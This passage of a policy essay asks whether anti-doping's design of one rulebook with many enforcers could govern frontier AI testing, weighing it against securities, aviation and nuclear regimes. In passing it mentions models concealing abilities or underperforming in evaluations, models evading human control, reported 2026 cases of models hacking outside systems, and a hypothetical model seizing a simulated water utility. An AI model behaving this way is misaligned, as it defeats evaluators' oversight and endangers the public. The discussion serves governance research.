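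The Cato Institute argues that loose supervision leaves a private body with too much public power, while close supervision brings back the delays self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Securities regulation moved toward closer supervision. Congress gave exchanges wide freedom in 1934, with the government holding its powers in reserve, but in 1975 it greatly expanded the Securities and Exchange Commission's control over their rules and penalties.

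Thomas points out that the president can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies, and therefore relies on the private board for political independence. But if the courts insist that the agency has the final say, the president can influence the outcome through the agency. The board could still make interference slower and more public.

A body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies, and some of its findings could help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A small group with security clearance would pass on intelligence about threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests. Nguyen and colleagues want these rules in place before the first classified finding, because officials tend to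 classify more and more when nobody has set limits.

Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. Thomas would require foreign developers to follow the rules without giving them a vote, and notes that foreign nationals cannot get the clearances needed for the most sensitive tests.

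These positions are compatible, since an allied government can have a seat even if foreign companies do not. But the seat would be less useful to an ally that could not see the classified evidence. That ally would probably have to accept some ratings on trust or test the model itself.

### Splitting up the central body

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the central work into three parts with different sources of money:

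| Part of the work | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Defining what "safe" and "tested" mean | A standards process free of industry influence | Only sources outside the AI industry |
| Building shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons | AI companies |
| Evaluating models | Institutions with a record of public-interest work | Long-term commitments from AI companies, tied to access to their models |

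Companies would thus pay for the tools without influencing what counts as a pass. They would also have to commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. The first row is the weak point, because Nguyen and colleagues do not identify a dependable source for the neutral money.

The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June, plans to turn general international standards into specific criteria that an assessor can check. Its first members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so companies would help write the criteria for judging their own products. Their involvement gives Appia expertise and makes companies more likely to use its criteria, but it also means that Appia fails the test that Nguyen and colleagues set for neutral standards. Public bodies could reasonably use Appia's work as a draft,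 but they should decide for themselves what counts as a pass.

Appia also wants evidence to be reusable. If a developer shows that a model meets certain criteria, a bank that builds a service on the model could use that evidence instead of starting again. Kalkar and colleagues warn against automatically applying a finding to a different use, group of users or jurisdiction. A model that is safe for drafting emails may be unsafe for screening job applicants. The bank could sensibly reuse the developer's test results if it uses the same version of the model, but it would still need to test its own service.

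The Cato Institute would instead divide evaluation by subject. Private evaluators of cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and those of biological risks to the health department. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would decide which models were powerful enough to need testing and set a minimum standard for all evaluators. A federal agency would either make any decision to punish a developer or block a model, or promptly review that decision before it took effect.

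This would reduce the constitutional problem and let each agency supervise work it understands. The Cato Institute recognises that developers might seek out whichever evaluator seemed easiest. To limit that choice, a model that could help with both hacking and biological weapons should have to satisfy both kinds of evaluator. But no existing agency is responsible for some dangers, such as a model that evades human control, so somebody would need to cover whatever the others left out.

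### Beyond one country

A shared standard could spread without any international authority. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a network of national institutions that establish common methods and recognise one another's evidence. Google has suggested going further, with each country testing its own companies' models and accepting other countries' approvals. Each country would then depend on the others to test strictly, much as EU members do with cars. Because the few leading developers are mostly American, nearly every country would depend on the American authorities.

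The Trager plan would add a check on those authorities. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries whose governments regulated AI well enough. National regulators, rather than the organisation, would license companies and models under their own laws, and the organisation would check whether they did it properly. The plan borrows from the international bodies for aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how well countries fight money laundering.

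Member countries would enforce the standards through trade. They could ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The organisation could require both restrictions for certification, so a country that kept exporting these chips to an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate.

The import ban and chip controls would give governments a strong reason to comply, especially if they needed foreign chips. The ban would be harder to apply because, as more companies use AI in design, accounting and customer service, almost any product could fall under it. Customs officers could not tell from a shipment of furniture which model had helped to design it. The chip controls look more practical because few companies make the most advanced chips. But they would put little pressure on the countries that already control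 the supply, including the United States, whose developers the organisation would most need to cover.

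## Does the anti-doping design carry over to AI

Nobody appears to have published a full proposal to test AI the way sport tests for doping. Casini (2009), in *Global Hybrid Public-Private Bodies*, asked whether WADA could be a model for global administration in general, long before governments considered testing AI. Writers on AI usually draw on other precedents. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new bodies and sorts them into seven models. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, finds that scholars borrow from nuclear inspection, civil aviation, climate science and financial standard-setting.

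Reconstructed from how anti-doping works, the argument for copying it would be:

1. The standard-setter can define a violation in advance.
2. A common test can detect it.
3. Exclusion by local enforcers costs violators enough to deter others.
4. Local enforcers will exclude their own champions.
5. When they don't, the centre can correct them.
6. Therefore one rulebook with many enforcers will keep violations rare.

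Sport doesn't fully satisfy these premises itself. Its tests miss most dopers, and Russia protected its champions for years. An AI regime could also be useful without being perfect, but its mistakes could be much worse. These are the main differences:

| Sport | AI | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Many athletes | A handful of frontier developers | Testers can watch each one closely, but every case is a big one |
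| A fairly stable list of banned drugs | Capabilities that change within months | Tests need faster updates |
| Events can shut out cheats | Models reach users over the internet | One country's ban leaks |
| A ban stops one person | A ban can cut off millions of users | It is easier to block a model before release |
| Doping mainly harms rivals | A dangerous model can harm outsiders | Missing a violation costs more |
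| Tests look for something already done | Tests must predict what users could do | A clean result means less |

### Defining the violation

Anti-doping rules ban a steroid whatever the athlete's purpose, but a dangerous AI capability is often useful too. A model that finds flaws in software helps people repair them as well as exploit them. The violation would therefore have to be something the developer does, such as releasing a model that crosses a danger threshold without the agreed safeguards.

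Thresholds go out of date. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available, and warn that international standard-setting tends to be slow. By June, a threshold set in January could miss a new danger or restrict a model that anyone can already download.

The best reply is that the Prohibited List changes too. Church Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, describes such lists as expanding. AI rules could, like WADA's, separate duties that change slowly from test methods that change quickly. Paskov and colleagues propose a standing taskforce of independent researchers to keep evaluation standards current under the EU's AI Act.

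A taskforce can't write a test for a danger nobody has thought of. But some of the Code's violations need no laboratory finding, and these would carry over to AI easily, and better than the list of banned substances would. Refusing a test, tampering with one or hiding a result could be violations however capable models become. Releasing an untested model could be another.

### Detecting it

Evaluators cannot yet compare AI test results as reliably as laboratories compare urine samples. Secrecy is also a problem, because testing on the developer's servers can reveal the questions to the developer, and developers don't want to give evaluators a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system).

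MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial that protected both the test prompts and the model's weights. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts from an existing safety test. Both sides approved the code in advance. The encrypted prompts and the weights then went into a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment whose hardware can prove which software it is running. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private prompts.

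The trial shows that a common test can stay secret, at least for a small model answering harmful prompts. Testing an agent that works for hours with outside tools would be harder. Keeping a test secret also doesn't reveal abilities that a model conceals, which is why *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) considers mandatory evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

Sport has something similar to testing before release. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, athletics keeps a pool of about 500 elite athletes, usually the top ten in each discipline, for testing without notice outside competition. Evaluators could similarly visit AI developers unannounced while the developers are training a model or using it internally.

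Such visits would fill a gap. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knew about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. Both have promoted licensed private evaluators, so they have a stake in the debate, but their point holds no matter who does the checking.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, few enough for evaluators to work inside all of them throughout the year. No anti-doping agency could monitor its athletes that closely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. If evaluators attached a level to each result, a foreign regulator could see how thorough the evaluation had been.

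### Making exclusion hurt

Moston and Engelberg explain in *Anti-doping controls* that anti-doping assumes athletes will not dope if they expect to be caught and severely punished. AI developers are easier to punish severely than to catch. The policy writer Dean Ball writes in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in Hyperdimensional, that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in its first few months on the market, before competitors catch up.

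Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model could earn $500 million in its first month and 30% less in each later month. If a regulator delays it for three months while competitors keep improving, the developer loses the three best months. The share of total earnings lost is:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

Making the exclusion complete is harder. A banned athlete has few places left to compete, although the Enhanced Games tried to provide one. A developer whose model is blocked in one country can sell it in others or use it internally. The developer can also publish the weights, after which nobody can take the model back.

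In June 2026, however, US export controls alone did close the whole market to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred access only for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the company shut off both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) attributes the worldwide shutdown to the difficulty of restricting access by nationality. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). It lifted the restrictions after about three weeks, according to DW.

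So governments can control access to the AI market, but most of that power belongs to the few that have frontier developers in their jurisdiction. The US government can stop an American company from selling anywhere, while the EU can stop it only from selling in Europe.

A ban also affects a model's users. Sport can carry on without one cyclist, but a hospital may depend on software built on the model. Regulators would hesitate to ban the model, and developers would know that. Blocking a model before release avoids most of this problem because nobody depends on it yet. For models already in use, a fine may be a more believable threat. Stanford Law School argues that sport relies too much on banning athletes and should also hold the organisations behind them responsible. This is easier for AI regulators because the developer is already an organisation with money to lose.

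### Acting against one's own champion

A national anti-doping agency can build experience and a reputation on cases against little-known athletes. An agency enforcing AI standards would have almost no minor cases at the frontier, because each of the few frontier developers is a national champion whose success governments may consider a matter of national security.

The events of 2026 show that a government will sometimes act anyway. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the Trump administration, despite its public support for deregulation, moved against Anthropic and then OpenAI because it feared cyberattacks. The administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But the order to Anthropic was meant to protect American security by keeping foreigners out, so it is weak evidence that Washington would restrain an American company to protect people abroad.

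Who gets hurt matters a great deal. A country that protects a doper mainly harms foreign rivals, while one that approves a dangerous model also puts its own people at risk. That gives AI enforcers a reason to be strict that anti-doping agencies lack. It may still not be enough. Suppose a release brings the developer's home country a gain of 10 units and causes an expected harm of 40 units worldwide. If a fifth of the harm falls at home, the country loses only 8 and has a reason to allow the release:

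40 × 20% = 8

If 30% of the harm falls at home, it loses 12 and has a reason to block it. The harm to the world is the same in both cases.

Countries without frontier developers have less to lose from being strict, but they may lack the power to act. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that the institute cannot compel disclosure, demand changes or block a release.

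### Correction from the centre

WADA can overturn a lenient decision because athletes and federations have agreed to let CAS judge their cases. Its influence over governments comes largely from major events, because those who send teams must pledge to follow its rules, as PBS explains. Even with this leverage, the anti-doping system had serious weaknesses, which the Russian scandal exposed. By contrast, a country with leading AI developers doesn't need anyone's permission to compete.

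Appeals in sport are also too slow for AI evaluation. CAS banned Kamila Valieva more than two years after she gave the positive sample. A model might be obsolete by then, or thousands of people might have copied its weights.

Contracts are the best way to make up for the lack of central power. WADA built its authority on them, and only about five signatures would cover the frontier developers. Axios reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want outside testing before public release. Their companies could agree to accept a tribunal's rulings, including a temporary halt, much as athletes accept those of CAS. Cloud providers could require the same from customers who train large models. But a company could refuse to sign or later withdraw, and a deal among competitors to delay products might break competition law.

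The tribunal should differ from CAS. Play the Game's *Towards an entity countering crime, corruption, and other integrity breaches in sport* criticises CAS for lacking independence and transparency, and for being too expensive for individual athletes. Many of the people at risk from AI models can't afford lawyers, although the developers can. Rivals generally can't appeal in sport, but an AI tribunal would need to let other governments appeal on behalf of people who might be harmed.

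### One dangerous model, two countries

Suppose a developer in Country A submits a new model for a shared evaluation before release. The model takes over a simulated water utility in 12 of 40 attempts, and the agreed limit is two. Both countries accept the result. Country B blocks the model until the developer improves its safeguards. Country A allows it because it thinks the existing safeguards are good enough.

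Worldwide sales would earn the developer 100 units: 50 in Country A, 20 in Country B and 30 in other member countries, which normally follow Country A. Better safeguards would satisfy everyone but cost 30, including the delay. The developer would then keep 70. This is what it would earn if it released the model unchanged:

| | No market-access penalty | Market-access penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No central appeal | 80 | Between 50 and 80, depending on who joins in |
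| Successful central appeal | 80 if Country A ignores the ruling | 50 |

Without an appeal or a penalty, the developer releases the model unchanged because 80 is more than 70. Country B's ban does little to protect it, since a criminal in Country A can use the model to attack Country B's water supply.

If there is only a right of appeal, Country B can ask a central tribunal to review the approval. The tribunal may decide that Country A was right about the safeguards, in which case Country B should lift its ban. If it decides Country A was wrong, other countries have a reasoned ruling to consider. But if Country A ignores the ruling and the others do nothing, the developer still earns 80.

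If the only penalty is loss of market access, Country B can ask the other countries to exclude the model, but no neutral body rules on who is right. Country A will probably accuse Country B of protecting its own technology companies. If every other country joins in the exclusion, the developer is left with only Country A's 50 units and improves the safeguards. The same pressure would work even if Country B had made a mistake.

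With both, a ruling against Country A closes every other market to the developer. The developer improves the safeguards because 70 is more than 50. The threat of such a ruling might itself make Country A more careful from the start.

This works only if the model stays unreleased during the appeal. Unlike decisions in sport, which normally stay in force, an approval should wait if the shared test has found a danger above the limit. Using the earlier invented sales figures and counting three weeks as 0.7 of a month, a three-week wait would cost the developer:

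1 − 0.7^0.7 ≈ 22% of its earnings

That is a high price, so the wait should not apply to every release.

The result also depends on Country A's share of the market. If Country A's market were worth 75 units instead of 50, the developer would earn more by selling the unsafe model at home than by fixing it. The other countries would also lose access to the model, and they might give in first if most of the best developers were in Country A. The design therefore works best against countries that need foreign customers, and the United States may need them less than most. Ball's essay suggests that it still needs them, because American data centres are being built on the assumption of a global market.

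### Where other models do better

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz argues that the comparison can provide useful concepts, show what won't work and widen the range of options, even if the two technologies are as different as critics often say. A comparison with anti-doping can do the same, so the useful question is which premises another model would support better.

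Aviation is a better model than anti-doping for testing AI before release. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where outsiders could be badly hurt, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and checks were expensive. In aviation, they were heavily involved in designing the checks, collecting the evidence and judging it. The study did not measure which regimes worked best, but it recommends direct public involvement in the most safety-critical AI evaluations. That could require hundreds of staff in a large jurisdiction.

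Aircraft are also much easier to turn away than internet connections. This makes aviation's approach harder to apply to AI, though Ho and colleagues suggest that countries could refuse AI from places without international certification, much as they close their airspace to flights from uncertified jurisdictions.

Nuclear safeguards offer a way to detect violations without relying on how a model behaves in a test. Inspectors track physical material, and AI inspectors could track advanced chips and large data centres. Underperforming in an evaluation doesn't hide the computing power used to train a model. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and once a model's weights are released or leaked, anyone can copy them without a data centre. Inspectors could also find a large training run without learning whether the resulting model was dangerous.

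*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its first phase would include evaluating frontier models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that any such body would face slow diplomacy and the risk of capture by industry. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its own rules, so it is not clearly a better model for enforcement than WADA.

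Nuclear history also shows a risk of central control. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international organisation would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. According to research that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might see an American-led AI standards body the same way.

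Financial self-regulation excludes firms more effectively within one country. According to Lawfare, FINRA's rules cover at least one side of virtually every American securities trade, so a firm it expels has few other places to do business. FINRA has no similar power over foreign markets. Nguyen and colleagues add that FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas a test of a frontier model could.

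Anti-doping's main advantage over the international regimes is that the centre can challenge a single decision. The aviation, shipping and financial bodies that Ho and colleagues describe mostly check whether countries have adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them. Such a review could show that Country A's regulator was too lenient, but perhaps only after the dangerous model had gone on sale, whereas an appeal could stop the model before release.
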